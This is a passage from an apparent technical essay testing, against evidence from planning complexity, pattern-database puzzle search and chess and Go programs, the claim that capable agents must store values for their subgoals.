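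Several planning results are no longer proven. Bäckström and Jonsson's *Time and Space Bounds for Planning* had found that many classes of planning problem divide sharply into those with a polynomial-time algorithm and those that need more than subexponential time. The polynomial algorithms are unaffected, but the lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis no longer have a proof. The argument that the algorithm for observable POMDPs is the best possible also depended on the hypothesis.

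Karimi and Tan (2025) proved one result of each kind in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*. They studied agents whose features predict the value of every policy in a set, and that must do about as well as the best policy in the set. For policies that always take the action with the highest score, they proved the problem NP-hard, and this result still stands. For policies that choose at random but favour high scores, they proved an exponential bound from the randomized hypothesis. That bound is now unsupported, but the problem is NP-hard in this case too.

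A lower bound may still be true after its proof is lost, as Fortnow points out. The new algorithm is also far from practical. Ignoring the hidden constant, the factor log log *n* / √log *n* (base 2) is about 0.97 for a million variables and falls to one half only at about 10^77 variables. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from the algorithm's parameters that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the standard method that SAT solvers already use.

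A faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not automatically speed up planning, because translating a problem into 3-SAT usually adds variables. The robot's seven actions amount to 14 yes-or-no choices, two for each action, but a straightforward formula also needs five variables for the state at each of eight moments, which brings the total to 54. Fortnow makes the same point about the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities. The translation adds so many variables that the new 3-SAT algorithm does not beat the best existing method, which takes roughly 2^*n* steps for *n* cities.

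### From hardness to stored subgoal worth

These theorems do not support premise 5, that capable agents must store what their subgoals are worth. The time bounds apply to every algorithm, including one that looks up stored values, because the agent has to compute those values at some point, if only in training. For some planning problems, standard assumptions even imply that no store of reasonable size would be enough.

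The theorems are also about worst cases. An agent with limited computing power cannot solve every instance of a hard problem, so it has to approximate or exploit some regularity in the problems it meets. Fortnow notes that P ≠ NP is compatible with SAT solvers and neural networks that work well on the problems people care about. Approximation alone is not always enough, since the bound of Weisz et al. holds even when a small loss of reward is allowed. Useful regularities include few available actions, observations that soon reveal the state, values that depend on a few known features, and tasks that split into nearly independent subgoals. None of the theorems implies that an agent has to exploit the near-independence of subgoals rather than another regularity, or that it has to store a value for each subgoal if it does.

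Many practical tasks are much easier than the general theorems suggest. Malte Helmert analysed the standard test domains of automated planning in 2003 and found that in many of them finding some plan is easy but finding the shortest is NP-hard. One example is the blocks world, in which a robot arm has to rearrange stacks of blocks. The arm can do this without search or stored values by putting every misplaced block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up. This moves each misplaced block at most twice, and any plan has to move it at least once, so the result is never more than twice as long as the shortest plan.

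A robot with parcels for forty sites can finish the job by visiting them in any order, but finding the shortest round is a travelling salesman problem, for which 2^*n* is about 10^12 when *n* is 40. Premise 1 is therefore much stronger for an agent that needs the best plan than for one that only has to finish the job. A delivery company might well care about the difference, since a round twice as long takes the robot twice as much time.

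Some domains are hard even when the plan need not be optimal, often because the agent cannot undo its mistakes. Helmert found that deciding whether a delivery is possible becomes NP-complete in a transport domain with limited fuel. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, is PSPACE-complete. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

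## Stored distances to the goal in puzzle search

In puzzles such as the Rubik's Cube, researchers can measure how much a given amount of storage helps by storing exact distances in a table and counting how many positions a program still has to search. Worst-case theorems do not show this for a particular problem.

### How A* and IDA* use an estimate

The standard method for finding a cheapest plan is A*, which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968. For every state it reaches, A* computes

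*f* = *g* + *h*,

where *g* is the cost of the cheapest known path from the start to that state and *h* is a heuristic estimate of the cost-to-go. The sum estimates the cost of a whole plan that passes through the state. A* always extends the state with the lowest *f*, and it stops when that state is the goal.

Suppose the delivery robot's heuristic ignores the lock. Its estimate from the yard is 3, for driving to the door, going in and setting the parcel down, but the true cost without the key is 7. A* first tries the depot door, where *g* is 1 and *h* is 2. The door is locked, so A* tries the office next, where *g* is 1 and *h* is 4. From there, *f* rises from 5 to 7 as the plan grows to include the key. If *h* were the exact cost-to-go, *f* would be 7 all along the best plan and higher everywhere else, so A* would follow that plan to the goal without detours.

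A heuristic is *admissible* if it never overestimates the cost-to-go. The robot's heuristic is admissible because removing a lock can never make a delivery longer. With an admissible heuristic, the first complete plan that A* selects has the lowest cost. Every open alternative has an *f* at least as high as that plan's cost, and completing it cannot cost less than its *f*. An overestimate breaks this guarantee because it can raise the best plan's *f* so much that A* selects a worse plan first.

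A* keeps every state it reaches in memory, which soon runs out on a large puzzle. *Depth-First Iterative-Deepening* (Korf, 1985) introduced IDA*, which stores only the path it is currently following. It abandons a path as soon as *f* exceeds a limit. If it finds no solution, it raises the limit to the lowest *f* among the abandoned paths and starts again. The repetition adds little work because the last round is by far the largest. On the Rubik's Cube, the earlier rounds add about 8% to the work of the last one.

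### Building a pattern database

A *pattern database* is a table of exact costs for a simplified version of a puzzle. Culberson and Schaeffer (1998) explained the method in *Pattern Databases*, using the 15-puzzle. This is a 4 × 4 frame with fifteen numbered tiles and one empty square, and the player slides neighbouring tiles into the empty square until the tiles are in order. It has about 10^13 positions. One of their tables works like this:

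1. Ignore part of the puzzle. Keep track of the empty square and the seven tiles that belong in the bottom row and the right-hand column, and treat the other eight tiles as identical. This leaves about 519 million reduced positions.
2. Search backwards from the goal. Find every reduced position one move away from it, then every one two moves away, and so on.
3. Store the number of moves at which each reduced position first appears.
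4. When solving a puzzle, reduce each position in the same way, look up its number and use it as *h*.

The stored number is admissible because any solution of the whole puzzle also brings the seven tiles home, so it takes at least as many moves as the shortest way of doing that.

Culberson and Schaeffer built a second table for a different set of tiles and used the larger of the two values. On a standard set of 100 positions, their tables reduced the number of *nodes* (visits to a position during the search) 1,038-fold compared with *Manhattan distance*, which adds up how many squares each tile is from its place. According to Felner, Korf and Hanan's *Additive Pattern Database Heuristics* (2004), the running time fell only by a factor of twelve, so each node must have taken about 80 times as long.

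Culberson and Schaeffer describe a pattern database as a collection of solutions to subgoals. Each entry gives the distance to a subgoal, not the subgoal's value. The program uses these distances only to rule out paths that must be too long. It does not try to put the pattern's seven tiles in place first, and it accepts a solution only when all fifteen are in place.

### Adding the costs of separate groups

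A program with several tables could get a much better estimate by adding their values than by taking the largest, as long as the sum stayed admissible. A 2 × 2 puzzle with three tiles shows when the sum is admissible. The goal has the empty square at the top left, tile 1 at the top right, tile 2 at the bottom left and tile 3 at the bottom right. Suppose the puzzle starts with the empty square at the top left, tile 3 at the top right, tile 1 at the bottom left and tile 2 at the bottom right. The shortest solution takes four moves: tile 1 up, tile 2 left, tile 3 down, tile 1 right.

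Suppose tile 1 is in one group and tiles 2 and 3 are in another. If the tables count every move, tile 1 takes four moves to get home and tiles 2 and 3 take three. The sum is seven, which is too high because both tables count the same first three moves. If each table counts only the moves of its own tiles, tile 1 needs two moves and tiles 2 and 3 need two between them. The sum is then four, which is the correct distance.

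A sum of this second kind is never too high. Each move slides one tile, so it belongs to only one group, and each group needs at least as many moves as its table gives. The sum can be too low, because it leaves out the extra moves that tiles in different groups force on one another.

Felner and colleagues report that four groups of six tiles gave the best optimal solver at the time for the 24-puzzle, the 5 × 5 version. Each group has about 128 million possible arrangements, while the whole puzzle has about 10^25 positions. IDA* with Manhattan distance alone would have taken an estimated 50,000 years to solve one random 24-puzzle on a 2001 computer. Holte (2014) reports in *Korf's Conjecture and the Future of Abstraction-based Heuristics* that Richard Korf later revised this estimate to 7,600 years for newer machines.

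### The first optimal solutions to random cubes

Distances from separate tables cannot be added in the same way for the Rubik's Cube, because each twist moves four corner pieces and four edge pieces at once. The program in Korf (1997), *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases*, therefore takes the largest value from three tables. One covers the eight corners and has 88 million entries, and the other two each cover six edges and have 43 million entries. The three tables took about an hour to compute and used 82 megabytes in total.

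The cube has 4.3 × 10^19 positions and 18 possible twists. Korf excluded redundant sequences, such as two twists of the same face in a row, which reduced the branching factor to about 13.35. The largest of the three stored values averages 8.9 moves. Korf's best version of Manhattan distance for the cube averages 5.5 moves, and he estimated that a search to depth 18 using it would take more than 250 years.

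Korf used the tables to find the first optimal solutions to random cubes. Of his ten cubes, one needed 16 moves, three needed 17 and six needed 18. The searches took between 3.7 billion and a little over a trillion nodes. At his program's speed of 700,000 nodes a second, the longest would have run for about 17 days.

### Time multiplied by memory

Korf conjectured that the number of nodes in a search, multiplied by the number of stored entries, is about the size of the state space. Let *n* be the number of positions and *m* the number of entries. A tree with branching factor *b* has *n* nodes at a depth of about log *n* / log *b*, which is roughly the length *d* of a typical shortest solution. By the same reasoning, the average value in a table, *e*, is roughly log *m* / log *b*. If the table lets the program search to depth *d* for the price of an unguided search to depth *d* − *e*, the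 number of nodes is

*t* ≈ *b*^(*d* − *e*) = *n*/*m*.

Korf's figures give an estimate of 4.3 × 10^19 / 173 million, or about 250 billion nodes, while his ten cubes took 353 billion on average. He noted that the derivation has two errors that partly cancel. The average value in a table is actually higher than log *m* / log *b*, but a search meets low values more often than a random sample would, because it abandons the positions with high ones.

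Grumser (2022) tested the conjecture on much larger tables in *Engineering Optimal Solvers for Rubik's Cubes*, a bachelor's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. His largest table covers all twelve edges and takes up nearly a terabyte. Building it took almost three days on a machine that could hold the whole table in working memory. With this table and one for the corners, his program solved 5,000 random cubes in an average of 78 seconds each.

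| Tables | Stored entries | Predicted nodes (*n*/*m*) | Average nodes measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korf, three tables, 10 cubes | 173 million | 250 billion | 353 billion |
| Grumser, four tables, 16 cubes | 1.6 billion | 27 billion | 9.2 billion |
| Grumser, all edges and corners, 5,000 cubes | 981 billion | 44 million | 150 million |

The conjecture is about three times too high for Grumser's four tables and three times too low for his largest ones, which is still a good fit across a 5,700-fold range of memory. Holte reports an even closer fit for single tables, using a refined version of the conjecture that replaces *m* with *m*/(1 + log *m*). The product of this term and the number of nodes varied by only about 13% across four cube tables of 15 million to 511 million entries.

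Holte is concerned about what the conjecture implies for bigger puzzles. Each extra row of tiles multiplies the number of positions, *n*, enormously, so time or memory has to grow exponentially too. If both grow at the same rate, each must grow with the square root of *n*. For the 24-puzzle, that means about three trillion table entries and three trillion searched nodes. Tables can be a hundred or a thousand times larger if they are stored on disk or spread over many computers, but Holte calls this "just a big constant factor".

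Holte also doubts that a table should be measured by its number of entries. In one simplified version of the Tower of Hanoi, 21 reduced states can be merged into six without changing any estimate. A program can also work out entries only when the search needs them. In experiments he cites, programs that did this used about 1% of the table to solve one puzzle.

### A constant saving in depth

Earlier analyses had concluded that a heuristic lowers the branching factor, which would make long searches grow more slowly. Korf, Michael Reid and Stefan Edelkamp found otherwise in a 2001 paper that Edelkamp (2002) reprinted in *Heuristic Search*. IDA* with a limit of *c* moves expands a node at depth *i* only if its heuristic value is at most *c* − *i*. Let *N*(*i*) be the number of nodes at depth *i* in the full tree, and *P*(*x*) the share of them with a heuristic value of at most *x*. The number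 of nodes the search expands is then

*N*(0)*P*(*c*) + *N*(1)*P*(*c* − 1) + … + *N*(*c*)*P*(0).

If the full tree grows by a factor of *b* at each level, raising *c* by one multiplies this sum by about *b*. A better heuristic makes the sum smaller but does not change how fast it grows with *c*. The formula assumes that one move never lowers the heuristic value by more than the move costs, which is true of pattern databases.

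For Korf's cube tables, the formula predicted the number of nodes to within 1% at every limit from 10 to 17 moves. A search to 17 moves generates about 114 billion nodes, as many as an unguided search to a depth of 9.8. The tables therefore reduce the effective depth of the search by about 7.2 moves, but each additional move still multiplies the number of nodes by about 13.

More storage brings small gains in search depth. Grumser's largest tables have 5,700 times as many entries as Korf's and reduced the average search about 2,400-fold, which is equivalent to searching three moves less deeply. Computing power has a similar effect in chess, where a tenfold increase adds less than one ply to an exhaustive search.

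If stored values only take a fixed number of steps off an agent's search, they help little when its tasks become ten times as long. This is a serious problem for the claim that stored values make long horizons manageable. The problem is hard to see in the Rubik's Cube because no position is more than 20 moves from the solution, so a large enough table covers most of the distance.

The saving can grow with the problem if the estimates do too. In the pancake puzzle, the player sorts a stack by flipping its top part over. Álvaro Torralba and Carlos Linares López split the stack into groups, looked up each group in the same table and added the results. Doubling the stack from 20 pancakes to 40 multiplied the number of positions by about 10^29 but the number of search nodes by only 120, according to Holte. The stored values work over a longer horizon in this puzzle because it splits into nearly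 independent parts, which is the condition in premise 4.

The constant saving is also limited to programs that must find a shortest solution. One program that Holte describes solves 9 × 9 sliding puzzles in two minutes, using Manhattan distance only to decide which positions to try first. Its solutions are longer than necessary, but it can find them even with this weak estimate.

### Learned heuristics

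DeepCubeA, which Forest Agostinelli, Stephen McAleer and colleagues published in 2019, replaced the table with a neural network. They trained it by dynamic programming on positions made by scrambling a solved cube. The target for each position was one move more than the network's lowest estimate among the neighbouring positions, with the solved cube counted as zero. A variant of A* then used the network's estimates to search for a solution. DeepCubeA solved every cube in its test set and found a shortest solution for about 60% of them.

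It missed the rest because its heuristic is not admissible. However, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025), in _Learning Admissible Heuristics for A*_, proved that A*'s solution is longer than the shortest one by at most the largest overestimate on the shortest path. If the network never overestimates by more than two moves along that path, the solution is at most two moves too long.

Futuhi and Sturtevant also trained networks to reproduce pattern databases for the cube, with an extra penalty for overestimates. The networks overestimated about one position in a million and gave better guidance than tables compressed to the same size. The network for the corner table learned every entry exactly. This approach needs a table to learn from, but the method in *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (2026) trains a network to avoid overestimates without any precomputed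 distances.

Networks matter most for puzzles where tables are impractical. The 4 × 4 × 4 cube has about 7 × 10^45 positions, and *Learning Shortest Paths with Generative Flow Networks* (2026) notes that optimal solvers with pattern databases do not scale to it. In 2025 Alexander Chervov and colleagues trained a network to estimate how many random moves separate a position from the solved cube. They used it to guide a search and found shorter solutions for 4 × 4 × 4 and 5 × 5 × 5 cubes than any other available solver. On the 3 × 3 × 3 cube, more than 98% of their solutions were optimal. *The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions* (2026) describes a tool for applying the same combination of learning and search to other problems.

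When the cube can be any size, finding a shortest solution is NP-complete. Accepting a longer solution helps here too, and *Solving Large Rubik's Cubes within a Factor of 2.37+o(1) of Optimal* (2026) guarantees a solution within a factor of the shortest length that approaches 2.37 as the cube grows.

### One table for one goal

All the tables in this section store distances to a single goal. If the 2 × 2 puzzle's starting position became the new goal, the old tables would still give 4 for that position and 0 for the old goal, so they would guide the search to the wrong position. Korf's hour of computing and Grumser's three days were worthwhile only because every cube they solved had the same goal.

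In some puzzles, tables built for one goal can be reused for another. The rules of the 2 × 2 puzzle treat all the tiles alike, so we can rename tile 3 as 1, tile 1 as 2 and tile 2 as 3. The new goal then matches the old one, and the tables work again. The colours of the Rubik's Cube can be renamed in the same way. Renaming doesn't work for the delivery robot, because the depot door has a lock and the office door doesn't. A table of costs for delivering to the depot can't be used for bringing a parcel back to the office, and an agent with many goals would need a table for each.

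The alternative is a heuristic that takes the goal as an input. Futuhi and Sturtevant's main analysis assumes all problems share one goal, but they extend it to networks that also receive the goal. They show that the number of training examples needed for reliable estimates depends mainly on the size of the network, not on the number of states.

Language models can also write such heuristics as programs. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp described a planning domain to a language model, asked it for several heuristics in Python and kept the one that did best on training problems. The chosen programs solved many more new problems than the standard general-purpose heuristics, although the planner that ran them was much less optimized than its competitors. Each program takes the goal and the state as input, so it works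 for every goal in its domain. It computes each estimate when needed and doesn't use a table of distances.

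## Why chess and Go programs combine search with a learned value

A puzzle solver can use a table of distances to one fixed goal, but in chess and Go an opponent chooses every other move, and no table covers a whole game. Strong programs for these games therefore search a few moves ahead and estimate how the rest of the game will turn out. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways in which learned estimates shrink the search. An estimate of a position's value reduces the depth, because the program can stop at that position instead of playing on. A policy reduces the breadth, because the program can concentrate on the moves with the highest probabilities. The savings have to be very large, especially in Go, which has about 250 moves per position and games of about 150 plies. Its full tree has roughly 10^360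 leaves, compared with Shannon's estimate of 10^120 games for chess.

### Stored scores from Samuel to Stockfish

Arthur Samuel built a checkers program on this plan at IBM in the 1950s. It searched a few plies ahead and scored the final positions with a weighted sum of features, such as the difference in the number of pieces. It also saved positions on magnetic tape with the scores its searches had produced, about 53,000 of them by 1959. If a three-ply search ended at a saved position whose score came from an earlier three-ply search, the program was in effect searching six plies ahead. Samuel had to lower each score slightly for every ply it was passed back up the tree, because a quick win and a slow one would otherwise have got the same score.

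Samuel's second method changed the weights instead of saving positions. After each search, the program moved its own score for the current position towards the score the search returned. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* traces temporal-difference learning, in which earlier estimates are adjusted towards later ones, back to this program. Scores learned only from one another can end up consistent but unrelated to winning. Samuel guarded against this by fixing the weight on the piece difference by hand.

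IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 100 to 200 million positions a second and scored them with about 8,000 hand-made features. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar design in Stockfish, the open-source program that won the 2016 computer championship. Stockfish added up points for material, mobility, pawn structure, king safety and many other features. The sum is reliable only in quiet positions. If the search stops just after White's queen has taken a defended pawn, White appears to be a pawn ahead, although Black is about to take the queen. Stockfish therefore followed captures and other forcing moves until the position was quiet before scoring it.

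Near the end of a game, programs can replace the estimate with the exact answer. An *endgame tablebase* lists every position with a few pieces on the board and gives its result under perfect play. Programs build it backwards from all the checkmates, much as Culberson and Schaeffer built their pattern databases backwards from the solved puzzle. The complete seven-piece set, finished in 2018, covers about 424 trillion positions and takes up 18.4 terabytes in its most compact form. The eight-piece set would cover about 38 quadrillion positions and need an estimated two petabytes, so researchers have built only part of it. A game starts with 32 pieces, so programs still need the estimate for earlier positions.

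Some tablebases store the distance to a subgoal. The compact seven-piece set gives the number of moves to the next capture or pawn move rather than to checkmate. A program that follows these distances can take a rook and mate on the third move when it could have mated on the second. It still wins, because the tablebase also records which positions are won.

Stockfish has used a small neural network to score positions since 2020. A move changes only a few squares, so the program can update most of the network's first layer instead of recomputing it, which keeps each evaluation fast enough for a search of millions of positions. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) notes that the network learned from the evaluations of an earlier Stockfish, which used human heuristics. Stockfish still uses its older search method, alpha-beta. *Out-of-distribution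 Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes Stockfish 17 as alpha-beta search with a neural evaluation and contrasts it with programs that learn by playing against themselves.

### Why Go resisted hand-made evaluation

Counting material is a fair guide in chess, since a player who is a queen ahead usually wins. In Go all stones are alike, and players try to surround territory with them. A group's survival can depend on a fight that takes dozens of moves to settle, and a single stone on the far side of the board can decide that fight. Counting stones is therefore a poor guide to who is winning. Alpha-beta search had reached superhuman strength in chess, checkers and Othello, but it did not work well in Go, where many researchers thought a good evaluation function was out of reach.

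The first real progress came from programs that stored no evaluation. *Monte Carlo tree search*, which Rémi Coulom introduced for Go in 2006, estimated a position by playing many quick games from it to the end and counting the wins. These games, called *rollouts*, used a simple, partly random policy. Programs of this type reached strong amateur level, but they had to work out every value afresh, which took thousands of simulated games per move.

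AlphaGo, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, combined search with two neural networks. A policy network learned to predict the moves of human experts, and a value network learned to predict the winner. When DeepMind trained the value network on complete human games, the network memorized the results, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on those games and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then generated 30 million games of self-play and trained on one position from each, and the two errors became 0.226 and 0.234. The trained network was almost as accurate as rollouts with DeepMind's strongest policy and used 15,000 times less computation.

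Silver and colleagues also removed AlphaGo's parts one at a time and rated each version on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Version of AlphaGo | Search | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and rollouts | Yes | 2890 |
| Policy network and rollouts | Yes | 2416 |
| Policy network and value network | Yes | 2177 |
| Value network and rollouts | Yes | 2077 |
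| Value network | Yes | 1655 |
| Policy network | No | 1517 |
| Rollouts | Yes | 1457 |

The versions without the policy network guided the search with a simpler policy that used hand-made patterns. Adding the learned value to a search that already had the policy network and rollouts gained 474 points, while adding the policy network to one that had the value network and rollouts gained 813. When the search had the policy network and only one way to estimate how the game would end, it was 239 points stronger with freshly computed rollouts than with the stored value. In 2016, a Go program could be strong without a learned value, but it played much better with one.

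### How AlphaGo Zero fills its store by search

In 2017, AlphaGo Zero dropped the rollouts, the human games and the hand-made patterns. Its single network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move, written **p**, and a number *v* between −1 and 1 that estimates the result for the player to move. The search stores four quantities for each move in its tree: a prior probability *P* from the network, a visit count *N*, the total *W* of the values found beyond that move, and their average *Q* = *W*/*N*.

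The program chooses a move by running 1,600 simulations, each with three steps:

1. **Select.** Starting from the current position, follow the move with the highest *Q* + *U* at every position until the path leaves the tree.
2. **Evaluate.** Add the new position to the tree and run the network on it once. The probabilities become the priors of its moves.
3. **Back up.** Return along the path, add 1 to each *N* and add *v* to each *W*, with the sign reversed for the opponent's moves.

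The term *U* is a bonus for moves that the search has neglected:

*U*(*s*, *a*) = *c* · *P*(*s*, *a*) · √(Σ_*b* *N*(*s*, *b*)) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

Here *s* is the position, *a* is the move, the sum runs over all moves *b* in that position, and *c* is a constant that sets how much the program explores. A move with a high prior gets an early bonus that shrinks with each visit, so after many visits the choice depends mostly on *Q*.

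Suppose a position has three moves and *c* is 1. Move A has a prior of 0.60, 20 visits and an average value of 0.20. Move B has a prior of 0.35, 4 visits and an average of 0.10. Move C has a prior of 0.05 and no visits, so its average counts as 0. The square root of the 24 visits is about 4.9, which gives totals of 0.34 for A, 0.44 for B and 0.24 for C. The next simulation tries B, which has the highest total. If it ends in a position that the network scores at −0.40 for the player choosing the move, B's average falls to 0 and its total to 0.29, so the following simulation returns to A.

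When the simulations end, the program turns the visit counts *N* into new move probabilities, **π**, in proportion to *N*^(1/τ). The *temperature* τ controls how strongly the program favours the most visited move. In the example, with τ = 1, the counts of 20, 5 and 0 become 80%, 20% and 0%.

These search results are the training data. The program plays against itself, searches at every move, and stores each position with its **π** and the final result *z*, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

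*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*′‖θ‖².

The first term pulls the value towards the actual result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, in the example from 60%, 35% and 5% towards 80%, 20% and 0%. The third keeps the parameters small, which limits memorization, and *c*′ sets its strength. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and that search produces better training data. Samuel's program used the same principle, but training now ties the value to the final result, so nobody has to fix a weight by hand.

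After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol (DeepMind, 2017). A larger version trained for 40 days.

AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), with the same settings in each game. It predicted the expected result instead of the chance of winning, because those games can end in a draw. In a 100-game chess match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72. It examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. The conditions were open to criticism because Stockfish had only a gigabyte of memory for storing positions and a fixed minute for every move. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

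DeepMind suggested that Monte Carlo tree search suits a neural network because it averages many evaluations, so their errors tend to cancel, whereas a single large error can decide the result of an alpha-beta search. Stockfish later succeeded with alpha-beta search and a neural evaluation, which is evidence that this difference matters less than it seemed.

The method is general, but the stored values are specific to one game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, points out that a network trained for chess or shogi cannot play Go well. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, just as the puzzle solvers needed a separate table for each goal. A successor, MuZero, learned its own model of the game instead of receiving the rules.

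### Strength with and without search

AlphaGo Zero's larger network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played without search, choosing the move it gave the highest probability. With search, its rating was 5,185. Search added 2,130 points, which would correspond to about 200,000 wins for every loss if the Elo formula still held over such a large gap. Yet a single pass through the network per move came within 90 points of the AlphaGo of two years earlier, which beat the European champion in 2015 with a search spread over 176 graphics processors.

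The same holds for chess. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. "Policy only" means playing the network's most probable move. "Value only" means trying each legal move once and choosing the one that leads to the best-scored position.

| Program | Policy only | Value only | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
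| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

A search of only 400 simulations still added more than 550 points over either program's policy alone. The gains shrink as the search grows. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), one network rose from 1,658 points without search to 3,251 with 100,000 simulations per move, but the last tenfold increase in simulations added only 137 points.

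Deep Blue and the 2016 version of Stockfish evaluated chess positions with hand-made values instead of learned ones, and both were stronger than any human. A program needs some estimate of the value of positions where its search stops, but it has to learn that estimate only if people can't write a good enough one by hand.

### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues tested how much search a network can replace. They had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds scoring every legal move in every position from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken 8,864 days on a single machine. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the scores. To play, the program scores every legal move and picks the best, without examining any replies.

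The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Fewer than 15% of the positions in the test games were in its training data, so it had not simply memorized them. Against other programs its rating was 2299, which was above AlphaZero's networks without search but 412 points below the version of Stockfish that had supplied the scores. *Stop Regressing* (2024) describes a better training objective, with which such a network matched AlphaZero with 400 simulations on chess puzzles, though not in games.

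Later networks are smaller and stronger. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a 191-million-parameter network on games in which Leela had searched 600 positions per move. On roughly the same scale, it rates 2374 when it plays its most probable move and 2466 when it scores the position after each legal move. Playing the most probable move takes less than a fiftieth of the computation that the 270-million-parameter network uses. Leela gained over 100 points when Monroe and colleagues used their network in its search, and versions of Leela with such networks beat Stockfish in several online tournaments. Better stored values have so far made the searching programs stronger too, so they have not closed the gap between playing with and without search.

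Further training for searchless play has added little. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) trained the Chessformer network through self-play without search and gained at most about 17 points. The network's accuracy fell with depth, from 99.9% on puzzles with a forced mate in one move to 92.6% on mates in three and 58.0% on mates in five. Training on puzzles alone raised general puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 96.8% but made the network about 260 points weaker in games.

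Many papers call these networks "grandmaster-level", but Miłosz and colleagues think this goes beyond the evidence. The ratings come from fast online games and matches between programs, and nobody has tested the networks at the slow time controls of serious tournaments. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, a 2026 analysis of the same network, reports the only other record against a person, a five-game exhibition that the network won 5–0 against a player rated above 2100.

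How far a network can replace search depends on regularities in the game. Suppose two players take turns adding A or B to a string, and a cryptographic hash function scrambles the string after each turn. The first player wins if the scrambled string begins with a 1 after ten turns. A program can check all 1,024 sequences almost instantly, but a network would have no pattern to learn because similar strings lead to unrelated results.

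### Look-ahead inside the network

A network that plays without an external search may still compute future moves internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) tested this in Leela's policy network, using puzzles with a single best line. The researchers replaced the network's internal activity on one square with its activity from a slightly altered position. This affected the output unusually strongly when the square was involved in future moves. Some of the network's components passed information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A simple classifier also predicted the best move two turns ahead from the internal activity with 92% accuracy.

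This is causal evidence of look-ahead, but along a single line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not identify the algorithm or test whether the network searches, meaning that it compares alternative lines. Cruz (2025) extended the work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found signs that the network processes positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence, although this varied greatly between positions.

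Look-ahead does not always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines "forgotten" puzzles, in which the winning move appears in the middle layers of Leela's network, but the network outputs a different one. The analysis attributes this to learned preferences that override the look-ahead. Miłosz and colleagues describe the override as a bias towards safer moves in the final layers.

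So "searchless" describes the program around the network better than the computation inside it. Hubinger and colleagues asked when training would produce a network that searches by itself, and Leela's network is a partial example. It looks ahead less deeply than a real search does, and it does the same amount of computation however difficult the position is.

### Language models and full engines in 2026

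General-purpose language models have been much weaker at chess than these specialized networks. Ruoss and colleagues report a rating of 1755 for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023, in games against other programs on Lichess. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) still describes language models as struggling with the game. They improve when they search. In 2024 John Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a language model on board games and used it both to propose moves and to evaluate positions in a Monte Carlo tree search. The system reached grandmaster strength while examining about as many positions per move as a human grandmaster.

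A newer model, ChessLFM, gains about 310 points from search, rising from 1687 to 2001, but takes about 30 times as long over each move. *CHSM8* (2026) reports this comparison and introduces three chess transformers that follow written instructions about playing style. They use no search, and they scored between 48% and 60% against ChessLFM with its search switched on. Better stored judgment can thus make up for the lack of a modest search, with the extra computation done in training instead of during play.

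Searchless networks are still weaker than full engines. On the rating list that *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* cites for 19 April 2026, Stockfish is rated 3652 and Leela 3444. Searchless networks are rated on other scales, so their ratings can't be compared directly with these. A rough comparison is possible because Monroe and colleagues tied their ratings to the tournament of Ruoss and colleagues. In that tournament, Stockfish 16, with 1.5 seconds per position, was rated 2935. This is 469 points above the best Chessformer agent, so Stockfish 16 would be expected to score about 94% against it. Today's engines are stronger than Stockfish 16 and usually have more time.

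### A value for the position, none for the queen

These programs support the claim that an agent facing a long horizon benefits from stored values, but not the narrower claim in premise 5 that it must store the value of its subgoals. AlphaZero's *v* is the expected result of the game from a whole position, and the program recomputes its estimates by search before every move. The network doesn't output a separate value for keeping the queen, so the search chooses a queen sacrifice if the positions after it have higher values than the alternatives.

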